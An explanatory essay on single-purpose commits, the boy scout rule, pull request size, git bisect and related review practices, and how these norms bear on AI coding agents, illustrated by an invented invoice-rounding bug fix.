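# Single-purpose commits and the boy scout rule: two norms of software engineering and which of them coding agents should inherit

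## Commits, pull requests and cleanup: the basics and one example

Programmers who work in teams learn two habits about how much to change at a time. One is to give every recorded change a single purpose. The other, known as the boy scout rule, is to leave code cleaner than you found it. The habits can conflict when a programmer with one job to do comes across other code that needs work. The same conflict now arises for AI coding agents, which edit code on a person's behalf.

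### From an edit to a release

A team keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. Software called a version-control system manages that history, and the best known is Git. GitHub is a website that hosts Git repositories and adds tools for working on them together.

A project's history in Git is made up of commits. GitHub's *Commits* compares making a commit to saving a file. A commit records edits to one or more files, and Git gives it a unique identifier for those edits, their author and the time. The author also has to write a commit message, which briefly describes the change. Unlike an ordinary save, a commit stays in the history, and a programmer can later revert it, which means undoing that one commit while keeping the others.

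A Git commit stores the state of the whole project at that moment, not a list of edits, according to Git's glossary. Comparing two states produces a diff, which shows the lines removed and added. So if someone makes two unrelated edits and then commits once, the diff between the states before and after mixes both edits.

Several people usually work on a project at once, and they use branches to keep their changes separate. A branch is a chain of commits that starts from some point in the project's history and grows independently. One branch, called the default branch (and often named "main"), holds the agreed version of the code. A programmer who takes on a task starts a new branch from it, and her commits there don't affect the default branch until someone merges the two. In a merge, Git finds what has changed on each branch since they split and applies both sets of changes. If the changes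 conflict, for instance because two people have rewritten the same line, a person has to decide which version to keep.

Merging alters the code that everyone else builds on, and many teams want a second person to review the change first. On GitHub, the author requests a review by opening a pull request, which proposes merging one branch into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists its parts as the discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, on which reviewers can comment line by line. Google has a near-equivalent called a changelist, or CL, and Linux kernel developers send each other patches, often as a series. A pull request may contain one commit or dozens, whereas a Google author uploads a single change and commits it after review. A rule about "one change" can therefore apply to a commit in one place and to a whole pull request in another.

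In code review, someone other than the author reads a change, often before it enters the code base. In Google's description of its own procedure, the author uploads a snapshot of the change with a description, and the review tool displays the diff. She reads it over, then mails it to one or more reviewers, who comment on it. Some comments require an answer and others are only for information. She revises the code, uploads a new snapshot and replies, sometimes over several rounds. A satisfied reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me", and by default one such mark is enough. The change also needs approval from an owner of that part of the code base and from an engineer with a company qualification in the programming language, although in most reviews one person fills all three roles. The author then commits the change.

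The order differs a little in the workflow GitHub recommends. The author first commits to her branch, then opens a pull request that summarizes the changes and the problem they solve, adds commits in response to comments, and merges after approval. Repository owners can have GitHub block the merge until a reviewer has approved the pull request.

A merged change may not reach users until it is released, or deployed, which means putting the new version on the servers or devices where people run it. Teams differ in how long they wait to do this. NJIT's teaching slides *Lecture 11 Code Review* include a remark by Alan Fineberg, an engineer at the business-listings company Yelp, who described a short wait. The reviewer clicks "Ship It!", and the author merges the branch for deployment the same day. Other teams let merged work accumulate and attach a version number to the commit they release.

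### Refactoring, cleanup and behaviour change

A behaviour change is an edit that alters what the program does, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Martin Fowler, the software developer whose 1999 book *Refactoring* spread the term, defines a refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". Fowler explains on the book's website that refactoring proceeds in small steps and that the program keeps working after each one. A typical step moves a block of code whose purpose is hard to guess into a function with a name that explains it.

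Programmers check that behaviour has stayed the same mainly with automated tests, short programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Workflows of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2014) separates refactoring from adding function, its term for any other change, by what a failing test means. A programmer refactors only while all the tests pass, so a test that starts to fail points to a mistake. When adding function, the programmer writes new tests and expects to break some existing ones.

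Fowler also writes that refactoring "isn't another word for cleaning up code", since it is one specific technique for improving code. Cleanup is a broader term for any edit meant to improve code without changing what the code does, including refactoring, renaming, removing unused code, and reformatting (changes to indentation, spacing and line breaks).

The boundary between cleanup and behaviour change is less clear than these definitions suggest. The Code Whisperer's blog post *What is Refactoring* traces the difficulty to Fowler's phrase "observable behavior", since, strictly speaking, almost any non-trivial edit risks changing something that somebody could observe. A new function name may turn up in an error log, and a tidier loop may run more slowly. For working purposes, the behaviour that counts is what a user or another program relies on, so a programmer sometimes has to find out who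 relies on what before she can say which kind of edit she is making.

### Coding agents

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, defines a coding agent as a system that runs a large language model (an AI model that generates text and code) in a loop with tools. The tools let the model read and write files, execute commands, run tests and consult documentation. The output of each step feeds the next, and the loop continues until the agent reaches its goal or meets a stopping condition. Monperrus's examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Devin.

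When a user types "fix the failing tests", Claude Code might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives this example and also describes how the agent handles a bug fix. It reads several files for context, makes coordinated edits across them, tests the result, and commits the changes if the user asks. How much the user has to approve depends on a setting. In one mode Claude Code asks before every file edit and shell command, and in another a second program screens most actions and blocks the risky ones.

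Some agents handle more of the steps leading to a release. Copilot cloud agent works in its own temporary environment, not on the developer's machine. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it creates the branch, writes the commit messages and pushes the commits (uploads them to the shared repository). The developer can review the work before deciding whether to open a pull request, or ask the agent at the outset to open one.

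Agents now review pull requests as well as write them, so the author and the reviewer in the procedures above can each be a person or a program. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, list several tools, including CodeRabbit, that post line-level comments and review decisions. They use the term "closed-loop AI review" for a pull request in which an AI agent contributes the code and one or more AI agents review it. People may have reviewed these pull requests too, because the study's data leave out human reviews.

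### The two norms

The single-purpose norm is that a commit, or in some projects a pull request, should make only one logical change. *Posting patches*, in the Linux kernel documentation, applies this norm to patches, which can be reasonably large as long as each contains "a single logical change".

The boy scout rule is that programmers should check in every module a little cleaner than it was when they checked it out. A module is a unit of code, often one file. Checking it out means taking a working copy from version control, and checking it in means returning the edited copy. Robert C. Martin, a programmer and author of books on software craft, sets out the rule in "The Boy Scout Rule", a chapter of O'Reilly's collection *97 Things Every Programmer Should Know*.

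In principle, a programmer can satisfy both norms by putting cleanup in separate commits, since the single-purpose norm governs how she packages her changes and the boy scout rule governs which changes she makes. But under Martin's rule the module should already be better when she checks it back in. This ties the cleanup to whatever task brought her to the module, and it is easiest to put it in the commit she is already writing. Even if she splits the commits, she still has to decide how much unrequested cleanup to include in a pull request that someone else must read.

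### The billing example

The following case is invented. A company charges its customers for metered use, and some of its invoices come out a cent short. The billing function rounds each charge to a whole cent before adding it to the total, when it should add everything up and round once. Three charges of 0.4 cents each round to nothing one at a time, but together they come to 1.2 cents, which rounds to one cent. A developer takes on the task of fixing this, and her fix changes three lines. In a diff, a minus sign marks a line that goes away, a plus sign marks a line that comes in, and the lines without a sign are there for context:

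```
   for (const item of invoice.items) {
-    total += roundToCent(item.price * item.units);
+    total += item.price * item.units;
   }
-  total += roundToCent(total * taxRate);
-  return total;
+  total += total * taxRate;
+  return roundToCent(total);
```

A diff shows a changed line twice, in its old form and its new form. In the figures below, a changed line counts once, and no line counts under more than one heading.

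While she has the file open, the developer notices four other things. A variable in the same function that holds the invoice's due date is named "d2". A small helper function that looks up the tax rate is copied in five files, including the billing file. Indentation throughout the billing file varies between two spaces, four spaces and a tab. And one line makes the program wait for half a second, which looks useless, with no comment to explain why.

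| What she sees | Lines to change | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| The rounding bug (her task) | 3 | Behaviour change |
| The badly named variable | 6 | Cleanup: a rename |
| Five copies of the tax helper | 40 | Cleanup: a refactoring, if all five copies do the same thing |
| Inconsistent indentation | 400 | Cleanup: reformatting |
| The half-second delay | Not counted | Unclear |

If she also renames the variable, merges the five tax helpers into one and reindents the file, the diff grows from 3 lines in one file to 449 lines in five. The fix then makes up less than 1% of the changed lines, and the reindentation almost 90%. Without the reindentation, the diff would be 49 lines, and with only the fix and the rename it would be 9.

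The delay is harder to classify. Deleting it is cleanup if it was left over from an old experiment, but if another system needs that half-second to finish its own work, deleting it changes behaviour and may introduce a bug. She can't tell which case applies from the code in front of her, so she would have to look through the history for the commit that added the line, or ask the person who wrote it.

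She has several options for the other three. She can submit only the three-line fix and leave the rest unmentioned, or record what she saw in the pull request description or in an issue, an entry in the project's to-do list. She can do the cleanup and give each piece its own commit in one pull request, or open a separate pull request for each piece. Or she can put all 449 lines into a single commit with the message "Fix rounding in invoices".

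Her manager could give the same job to a coding agent instead. When the agent opens the billing file, its input includes the same variable, helper, indentation and delay that the developer sees, and the instruction "fix the rounding bug" does not mention any of them. The resulting change could be 3 lines or 449. The developer could put the cleanup in a separate pull request, but GitHub limits Copilot cloud agent to one pull request per task. Unless someone gives it a second task, any cleanup it does has to go into the same pull request as the fix.

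## What makes a commit single-purpose

Whether the billing work belongs in one commit or several depends on what counts as one change. The Linux kernel project has one of the best-known rules for deciding this, and other open-source projects follow similar ones.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The basic rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* is to solve only one problem per patch. A bug fix and a speed improvement for the same driver (the code that operates a particular piece of hardware) go into separate patches, as do an update to an internal interface and a new driver that uses it. A single change across many files stays in one patch. Reviewers should be able to understand and verify each patch easily, and each should be justifiable on its own merits. A patch may depend on an earlier one if its description notes this. The kernel also has to build (turn from source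 code into a working program) and run properly after every patch in a series.

The size of a commit is a weak guide to whether it has a single purpose. According to the Linux kernel documentation on posting patches, a patch can add one field to a data structure or a whole new driver, as long as the contributor can describe it in one line. If the description keeps growing, the patch probably needs splitting. Contributors can also split too far. One developer posted the edits to a single file as 500 separate patches, which was poorly received on the mailing list. Contributors can write their code in a different order from the one in which they present it. Once the work is finished, they look at it as a whole and divide it in ways that make sense to a reader, which the documentation calls "a bit of an art".

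The rule developed alongside review by e-mail. From 1991 to 2002 the kernel project had no version-control system, and developers exchanged changes as patches. They still send each patch as plain text in the body of an e-mail, so that a reviewer can quote a few lines and comment beneath them. If a maintainer (a person responsible for part of the kernel) accepts the patch, the text above the diff becomes the commit message. Each e-mail therefore contains one change and its justification. A patch that solved two problems would need two justifications, and its replies would mix two discussions. Reviewers also have limited attention, so they ask for no more than about 15 patches at a time, and they may well pass over a patch that mixes a critical security fix with rearranged structures and reformatted code.

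### What "atomic" means

Programmers often call a single-purpose commit atomic, but the word has an older meaning in computing. A database transaction, which is a group of changes to stored data, is atomic if either all of the changes take effect or none do. For example, a bank transfer must never subtract money from one account without adding it to the other. Git's commits are atomic in this sense because Git records either the whole commit or nothing. CVS, an older version-control system, recorded changes file by file, so an interrupted commit could leave some files updated and others not. A commit can be atomic in the older sense however many purposes it has, so a single commit with all 449 lines of the billing diff would qualify.

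The programmer Jason Swett, in *Atomic commits*, goes back to the literal Greek sense of something that can't be cut. For him a commit is atomic if it is "about" one thing and nobody can divide it into smaller logical pieces. Other programmers add conditions. Drew DeVault (2019), in *Tips for a disciplined git workflow*, wants one change per commit, no splitting of that change unless each step is complete in itself, and code that compiles and passes its tests every time. Used this loosely, "atomic" combines several tests:

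- The purpose test asks whether every edit in the commit serves the same end.
- The runnability test asks whether the code still loads and can be tested after the commit.
- The undo test asks whether someone can later remove the commit without removing or breaking anything else.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, describe a small patch to a Python program on which these tests give different answers. The patch adjusts the logging level, which controls how much detail the program writes to its log. It also switches the program's default backend, the component that does a job behind the scenes, from "local" to "sqlite". The switch takes two edits, which look roughly like this:

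```
  BACKENDS = {
-     "local": LocalBackend,
+     "sqlite": SqliteBackend,
  }

- DEFAULT_BACKEND = "local"
+ DEFAULT_BACKEND = "sqlite"
```

When bootstrap.py loads, Python looks up the default name in the table of backends. If each edit gets its own commit and the table is edited first, the table contains only "sqlite" while the default is still "local", so the lookup fails and no test that imports bootstrap.py can load. The lookup also fails if the default is edited first, because the default is then "sqlite" while the table contains only "local". Jiang and colleagues therefore put the two backend edits in one commit and the logging edit in another.

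An author could still split the switch further, with one commit to add "sqlite" to the table, a second to change the default, and a third to remove "local". The program loads after each commit.

| How the author divides the patch | One purpose per commit? | Runnable after every commit? | Which commits can someone undo alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one commit | No | Yes | The only one, but logging and backend go back together |
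| Logging; table; default | Only on a narrow reading of "purpose" | No | Logging |
| Logging; table and default together | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Logging; add "sqlite"; change default; remove "local" | Only on a narrow reading of "purpose" | Yes | Logging and the removal of "local" |

Requiring only that the program run after each commit would let an author defend either one commit or four. An author who considered only purpose, and saw "register sqlite" and "make sqlite the default" as separate purposes, could defend the division that breaks the program.

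The undo test is too strict to be part of the definition. The kernel's rule allows one patch to depend on another, and nobody can remove an interface update by itself once a new driver uses it. In such a series, a maintainer can expect at most to remove the commits in reverse order. So the kernel's rule amounts to one purpose per patch and a working kernel after each. Patches that follow it are usually easy to undo.

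Researchers who evaluate automatic splitting also score these properties. In *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), a benchmark by Lin, Zhou and Li, coding agents split up a finished change that people originally made in several commits. Separate scores measure whether the new commits apply in order, how closely the grouping matches the original, and whether test failures stay confined to particular commits when the researchers reverse them one at a time. Almost all of the agents' commits applied in order, but the quality of the grouping varied widely. Commits can also apply in order and still leave code that doesn't run. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, four methods that don't check runnability left at least one version that would not load in 20.6% to 37.4% of the histories they produced.

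"Runnable" can be a looser or stricter requirement. Jiang and colleagues count a version as runnable if the testing tool can find and load its tests, even if some of them fail. Git's developers expect each of their own commits to pass the test suite and work without any later commit.

If the developer commits only the first of her three edits, the one that stops rounding each item, the program still loads, so the commit meets the weaker standard. But for three charges of 0.4 cents it now returns a total of 1.2 cents (the tax on so small a sum still rounds to zero), and nobody can pay a fifth of a cent. If the project has a test for whole-cent totals, that test would fail, and the commit would not meet Git's standard. A new test that exposes the rounding bug also belongs in the same commit as the fix, because it would fail if she committed it first.

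### Revert, blame and bisect

Single-purpose commits take extra work, and most of the benefit comes later, when something goes wrong and someone has to search the history. Developers do most of that searching with three Git commands.

The command `git revert` undoes one commit. Git compares the commit with the one before it, applies the opposite edits to the current code and records the result as a new commit. This works automatically as long as no later commit has changed the same lines or the lines next to them. Otherwise Git reports a conflict, which a person has to resolve by hand.

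*Git Commit Good Practice*, a guide from the open-source cloud software project OpenStack, describes a commit from 2012 that caused this kind of trouble. The author described it as a refactoring of the code that creates virtual machines, but also changed how the system forces a machine to reboot. The new method required a newer version of libvirt, the library that controls the machines, and reviewers missed this dependency. When things broke, the developers identified the commit fairly quickly, but they couldn't simply revert it because it contained so many unrelated changes.

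The same separation helps people who want to copy a change instead of removing it. Most Linux installations run kernels that distributors or vendors maintain separately from the main one, and those maintainers copy selected patches into them. If a patch also reformats the file, they have to take the reformatting too or rewrite the patch.

The command `git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line of a file, with its author and date. The developer in the billing example could use it to find the commit behind the unexplained half-second delay and read its message. If the message is "Wait for the payment service to register the invoice", she knows why the delay is there and not to delete the line. If the last commit to change that line reindented the whole file, she learns only who reindented it and has to repeat the search from the version before. Git can ignore changes in spacing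 when it traces a line, which helps here, but if a commit combined several purposes, it can't identify which part of the message applies to the line.

The command `git bisect` finds the commit that introduced a bug. The developer names one old commit without the bug and one recent commit with it. Git checks out a commit halfway between them, and she tests it and marks it good or bad. If it is good, the bug came later, and if it is bad, the bug came in at that commit or earlier. Either way about half of the candidates drop out, and Git picks the middle of the rest. With 1,000 candidates the number left after each test is

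500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1

which makes ten tests. In general the search takes about log₂ *n* tests for *n* commits, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Testing the commits one by one from the oldest would take about 500 tests on average. Because the number grows so slowly, small commits cost this search very little. If the team had split each of those 1,000 commits into four, the developer would need 12 tests instead of 10.

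The procedure depends on every test having an answer. If the version Git picks won't load, the developer can't tell whether it has the bug. She can skip it, and Git will choose another commit nearby. But according to Git's manual, if she skips a commit next to the one she is looking for, Git can't tell which of them was the first bad one. If commit 100 is good, commits 101 to 108 don't load, and commit 109 is bad, the search ends with nine candidates.

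A false test result does more damage because it can make Git blame the wrong commit. Suppose the bug came in at commit 800, but commit 500 crashes on loading for an unrelated reason and a test script marks it as bad. Git then searches only the earlier commits, finds no bad ones, and reports commit 500 as the source of the bug. Scripts can avoid this by returning a special exit code that means "cannot test this version".

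Git also has an option to follow only the default branch and treat each merged branch as one step, which is useful when a branch contains broken commits but the merged result works. The search then identifies a whole branch instead of a commit within it. Squash merging has the same effect because it turns a branch into a single commit as it joins the default branch.

Mixed commits make the result of a bisect less useful, though they don't slow the search. Suppose one of the five copies of the tax helper differed slightly from the others, and merging them produced wrong tax on refunds. With all 449 lines in one commit, `git bisect` still finishes in ten tests, but it ends at a commit called "Fix rounding in invoices". The developer has to search five files for the cause, and reverting the commit would bring back the rounding bug. If the helpers had been merged in a separate commit, she would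 have only 40 lines to read and could revert them without undoing the rounding fix.

Runnable, single-purpose commits can still mislead `git bisect`. If a series adds a large piece of new code and only the final patch switches it on, `git bisect` will blame the final patch for any bug in the new code, because the bug first has an effect there. Kernel contributors should therefore use new code in the patch that adds it whenever possible. This advice is in tension with the kernel's instruction to separate an interface from the driver that uses it. OpenStack's guide has a similar problem. It divides a commit that added a new way to store virtual disks into four: a new configuration setting, a set of classes for the existing kinds of disk, a refactoring that makes the old code use those classes, and the new kind of disk. Reviewers get smaller pieces to check, but nothing uses the classes until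 the third commit, so a bug in them would appear to come from the refactoring.

It is hard to say how often these benefits occur. Tekin Süleyman's *How focused commits make you a better coder* (2021) strongly recommends small commits, but he writes that he hasn't needed `git bisect` very often and that it works without small commits, though less effectively. He also quotes another developer, Mitchell Hashimoto, who used it to find an obscure bug in minutes and thought the search would otherwise have taken hours or days. These anecdotes suggest occasional large time savings more than daily ones. Süleyman also describes more immediate benefits. Planning work as small steps makes a difficult task manageable, and each commit gives the author a safe point to return to if the next step fails.

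### The billing example in commits

Under the kernel's rule, the billing work becomes four commits: the rounding fix, the rename, the merged tax helper and the reindentation. The three edits in the rounding fix stay together. Merging the tax helper touches five files but is also one commit, because it is one change. There is no commit for removing the half-second delay, because the developer doesn't yet know whether that would be cleanup.

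She may need a fifth commit if one of the five helpers behaves differently, because replacing it changes what the program does, and that change needs its own justification. The kernel's documentation has a related rule that a patch moving code between files should not also modify that code. A reviewer can then read the patch as only a move and look for differences elsewhere.

None of the four commits depends on another, so the program runs whatever their order, and the best order depends on what people are likely to do with the commits later. OpenStack's guide usually puts whitespace changes first, which makes the later diffs easy to read and revert. But the company is losing money on its invoices now, and if the fix comes first, the team can merge and release it without waiting for anyone to review 400 reindented lines. A maintainer can also copy the fix into an older release that still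 has the old indentation. However, reverting the fix later may cause a conflict, because the surrounding lines will have been reindented since. For a live bug, the better order is probably the fix, the rename, the helper and then the reindentation.

### Does "one change" depend on the description?

"One logical change" arguably has no fixed meaning. "Improve the billing file" covers most of the 449 lines, while "stop rounding each item" covers one. Swett calls atomicity subjective and says he commits "the smallest thing that can be considered complete", which leaves open what counts as complete. Written advice also varies. *a practical guide to micro commits* repeats a definition under which a commit may contain one renamed variable or one added statement, and OpenStack's guide tells authors to split whatever they can. The kernel project, with its story of the 500 patches, considers that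 much splitting excessive.

This vagueness matters less if we ask what people could decide about a change instead of how they would describe it. A commit contains two changes if someone could sensibly want to accept, reject, copy or undo one part without the other. The kernel's requirement that each patch be justifiable on its own merits is close to this test. A reviewer can approve the rounding fix and reject the new variable name, so those are two changes however the author describes them. Nobody can use the new default backend without its entry in the table, so those are one change, even though the author could describe them separately.

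This leaves a middle range in which good programmers will differ. The developer could merge the tax helpers in one commit, or create the shared helper and switch the files over one at a time, and either could be useful. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about research data, where developers' original commits are a useful reference but may not be the only reasonable way to divide a patch. A coding agent that groups edits differently from the original developer will score lower when its commits are compared with the developer's, even when a maintainer would have accepted either version.

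## One concern per pull request

Single-purpose commits mostly help people who search or repair the history later. A reviewer has to decide now whether to merge a change, so for her the norm becomes "one concern per pull request", where a concern is a purpose that someone could approve or reject separately.

In the kernel project, limiting each commit to one concern also limits each review to one concern, because each patch reaches reviewers in its own e-mail and then becomes one commit. The same is true at Google, where one changelist becomes one commit. On GitHub, a pull request can contain several commits, so an author can make every commit single-purpose and still open a pull request that fixes a bug, renames a variable and reformats a file.

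One useful warning sign, from *Why and how to make smaller pull requests* (Heaton, 2015), is that the author can't describe the change without saying "and also" several times. Heaton was adding a feature when he found that he first had to restructure the data model, and that he couldn't test the new model without restructuring the test code. Both extra changes were necessary rather than idle tidying, but they left his diff with three concerns.

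### Google's guidance on size

According to *Small CLs*, part of Google's published advice to engineers, a changelist should be one self-contained change. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, but the reviewer decides. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large across 50 files. Tests for the new behaviour belong in the same changelist, even though they make it longer.

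Reviewers at Google may reject a changelist for its size alone, and they usually ask the author to split it into a series of smaller ones. Authors know their own code well and tend to underestimate how much a reviewer has to take in, so Google advises them to err on the side of smaller changes. An author who can't find a way to split a change should get the reviewers' consent before sending it.

*In Praise of Small Pull Requests* (Harold, 2024), a one-page article from Google, explains why pull requests should be small. A reviewer will probably notice a reversed condition if the pull request contains only that condition and its test, but may well miss it in a 40-file pull request that does several things. A reviewer can also fit a small review between other tasks, whereas a large one has to wait for a free block of time. And if the author has started down the wrong path, a small pull request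 lets her find out after an hour of work instead of several weeks.

The size limits are rough. The code review chapter in Google's book on software engineering puts the limit for a small change at about 200 lines. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) collected other projects' rules in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* and found most of them vague. The kernel's rules for stable releases set a limit of 100 lines, but Phabricator, a review tool developed at Facebook, came with the advice that a commit should be "as small as possible, but no smaller". Counting methods also differ. GitHub counts an edited line as one deletion and one addition, so the three-line billing fix shows up there as six lines.

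### Small and focused

A change's size doesn't determine how many concerns it has. In the billing example, a developer who fixes the rounding, renames the variable and deletes the unexplained half-second delay would make a small change with several concerns.

| Pull request | Lines | Files | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding fix, rename and deleted delay | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Merged tax helper | 40 | 5 | 1 |
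| Reindented billing file | 400 | 1 | 1 |
| A function renamed throughout a code base (a further invented case) | 200 | 50 | 1 |

The ten-line pull request is well within any size limit but is probably the most dangerous of the four. A reviewer who expects a rounding fix may approve it without asking whether another system needs that half-second. Google's rule on files would count against the function rename, although a reviewer can check the rename quickly because every edit should look the same.

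Public Object's *Code Changes Should Be Small or Mechanical* recommends that each step in a big change be either small (under about 100 lines, excluding tests) or mechanical, such as an automatic rename or the replacement of one function call with another everywhere. The reviewer of a mechanical change knows its goal and can often predict the edits, so an unexpected edit stands out. This works only if the diff contains nothing but the mechanical change.

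Google makes similar exceptions. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that the company encourages small changes except for large deletions and automated refactorings. Google also lets authors include a small cleanup, such as a better local variable name, in a bug fix. But size still matters when a change has a single concern. O'Reilly's *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter from the same Google book, records that the company stopped making sweeping changes all at once long ago. Even a uniform edit is hard to test and undo when it touches thousands of files at the same time.

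### Stacked changes and the cost of waiting

An author who waits for approval of each small change before starting the next will wait four times for work split into four pieces. Google warns that this wastes a lot of time, and suggests having other work to switch to or finding reviewers who agree to respond immediately. Harold thinks small pull requests often work better when the reviewers sit near the author.

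Another way to avoid the wait is to stack changes by building each new one on top of one that is still under review. In GitHub's example in *About stacked pull requests*, the bottom pull request adds a login layer, the next adds the server functions that depend on it, and the top one adds the user interface. Each pull request targets the branch below it, so its reviewer sees only that layer's diff. Different people can review the layers at the same time, but the layers have to merge from the bottom up.

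Stacking reduces waiting but adds upkeep. If a reviewer wants a change at the bottom of the stack, the author has to rebase everything above it, replaying those commits on the new version and resolving any conflicts. Developers have long used tools such as Gerrit, Phabricator and Graphite to manage stacks. GitHub began a private preview of its own version on 13 April 2026 (InfoQ, 2026) and announced a public preview on 30 July (*Stacked pull requests are now in public preview*, 2026). GitHub now does most of the rebasing automatically. It also recommends stacks for work with AI agents, which can move from one task to the next with a pull request for each.

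In *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems*, Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 29,580 stacks from the records of about 400,000 changes in 15 projects at OpenStack, Wikimedia and ONAP, which makes software for running telecoms networks. Reviews of stacked changes took a median of 2.6 times as long as reviews of standalone changes of similar size.

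The results behind that figure differ widely between projects. For changes of 30 to 99 lines, the median review at OpenStack took 324 hours if the change was in a stack and 180 if it stood alone. At ONAP it took about 25 hours either way, and at Wikimedia the smallest changes finished sooner in a stack than alone. Some delay is unavoidable, since a stacked change can't merge before the ones below it. Developers may also stack work that is harder to begin with. Belhouchette and colleagues compared stacked and unstacked changes of the same size, so their results don't show whether four stacked changes of 100 lines will land sooner than one change of 400, which is what an author needs to know.

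Stacks are usually short. In 12 of the 15 projects, the median stack contained two changes. Mozilla's review tool MozReview handled series of small commits, but developers in most cases submitted only one or two at a time, according to mrcote.info's *More lessons from MozReview* (2017). Most tasks may not need more, or the work of maintaining a longer stack may put people off.

### Squash merging and the dispute over the unit

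How much the commits inside a pull request matter depends on how the project merges it. GitHub offers three merge methods. A merge commit joins the two branches and preserves every commit. A rebase merge replays each commit onto the default branch without a merge commit. A squash merge combines all the commits into one. If the developer puts all four billing commits in one pull request and her team squashes it, the default branch gains a single 449-line commit that covers everything in the pull request. Separating the commits then helps only a reviewer who read them one by one.

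Teams that squash have good reasons. Many branches contain commits with messages like "fix typo" or "address review comments", which record how the author worked more than what changed. The reviewer usually approves the final state, and automated checks often run only on that, so an earlier commit may never have worked. With squashing, every entry in the history is a change that someone reviewed as a whole. Authors also spend less time polishing commits that few people read.

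Some projects keep every commit instead of one entry per review, so that `git blame` and `git revert` still work on individual changes. Reviewers can also go through a long pull request one commit at a time. But authors must clean up their branches before merging, so that each commit has one purpose and runs.

A mixed pull request still causes problems when its commits are separate. Walter Bright, the creator of the D programming language, complained about such pull requests in *The case for small diffs in Pull Requests* (2016), a thread on the language's forum. Their commits were often unrelated, and when he wanted only some of them, he could only merge all or none on GitHub. Another participant pointed out that Git itself can copy single commits, but that bypasses the pull request.

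Both camps therefore have a reason to keep the pull request to one concern, because it is what a reviewer accepts or rejects. They differ about whether each commit inside it also needs a single purpose, and that depends on how the team merges. If commits reach the default branch intact, each needs a single purpose because people will later revert and copy them individually. If the team squashes, it can treat them as the author's notes. Stacked pull requests bring the camps closer, because GitHub squashes each one separately, so a stack of four leaves four commits, much like a kernel patch series.

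For the billing work, a team that squashes each pull request into one commit needs four pull requests to get four commits. A team that keeps the individual commits could put all the cleanup in one pull request and the urgent rounding fix in another.

### Do smaller changes merge faster?

Google's advice assumes that reviewers handle small changes sooner, and its own records support this. Sadowski and colleagues analysed logs of about nine million changes that went through the company's review tool between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change had 24 lines. The median wait for first feedback was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. Across changes of all sizes, the median review took less than four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier studies of AMD, Chrome OS and Microsoft. Small changes may be part of the explanation, but Google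 also expects quick replies and usually requires only one reviewer, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

Kudrjavets and colleagues measured how long pull requests took from opening to merging in 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. They analysed 826,259 usable pull requests. Half had 22 lines or fewer, and the median time to merge was about 17 hours.

They then ranked the pull requests by size and by time to merge, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together. The correlation was 0.26, so size accounts for about 7% (0.26 squared) of the variation in the time ranking. It was between 0.20 and 0.37 in every language, and between 0.13 and 0.30 in eight further projects that used Gerrit or Phabricator.

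Kudrjavets and colleagues conclude that size and time to merge are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Larger pull requests took somewhat longer to merge in every group, but size is a poor predictor of how long any particular pull request will take. This is compatible with Google's figures, because the first comment is only one step towards merging. A pull request may also wait for the author's reply, for automated checks or for someone to merge it.

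In the Gerrit records, Wikimedia's largest standalone changes were reviewed fastest. The median review took 1.6 hours for changes of under ten lines, 11.2 hours for those of 30 to 99 lines, and about 23 minutes for those of 1,000 lines or more. Belhouchette and colleagues don't explain the drop. Mechanical or machine-generated changes would produce it, because a reviewer can approve them almost at a glance.

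It is also unclear how much the advice on size affects what people write. The median change at Google, which has a strong norm of small changes, is about as large as the median pull request on GitHub, where rules vary by project. Many changes are small because the tasks are small, so the guidance matters mainly for larger tasks. In the GitHub sample, one pull request in ten had more than 381 lines.

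None of these studies timed the same piece of work submitted both whole and in parts. The weak correlation suggests that splitting alone won't save much time. If a 100-line pull request waits almost as long as a 400-line one, four small ones in sequence will take almost four times as long as the large one, unless people review them in parallel. A better reason to split a change is that a reviewer can reject one part without holding up the others.

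Small changes may also be accepted more often. Kudrjavets and colleagues review an earlier study of two open-source projects, FLAC and OpenAFS, which found that small patches were more likely than average to be accepted but couldn't show that size affected how long acceptance took. However, reviewers seldom reject a change for its size alone. In a study of Eclipse and Mozilla, excessive size was the reason for only 0.3% of rejections.

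## Keeping cleanup apart from changes in behaviour

Some programmers follow a narrower norm of keeping cleanup separate from behaviour changes, even when both serve the same goal. This overlaps with the single-purpose norm but isn't the same. A pull request with two unrelated bug fixes breaks only the single-purpose norm, because both edits change behaviour. A refactoring that makes a bug fix easier to write arguably shares the purpose of the fix, but a programmer who follows the narrower norm still submits the two separately.

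### Two hats and two kinds of pull request

The older version of the norm is about how a programmer works from minute to minute. Fowler explains it with a metaphor from the early days of refactoring, in which a programmer has one hat for refactoring and another for adding functionality. She may swap hats every couple of minutes but never wears both at once.

Refactoring should be kept separate from adding functionality because a failing test means something different in each. If a programmer does both at once and a test fails, she can't tell whether she has made a mistake or just hasn't finished.

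In test-driven development, programmers write a failing test, make it pass with simple and even crude code, and only then clean up. In the billing example, the developer would first write a test that expects one cent for three charges of 0.4 cents, then change the rounding until the test passes, and then rename the variable "d2". If a test fails after the rename, she knows the rename caused it.

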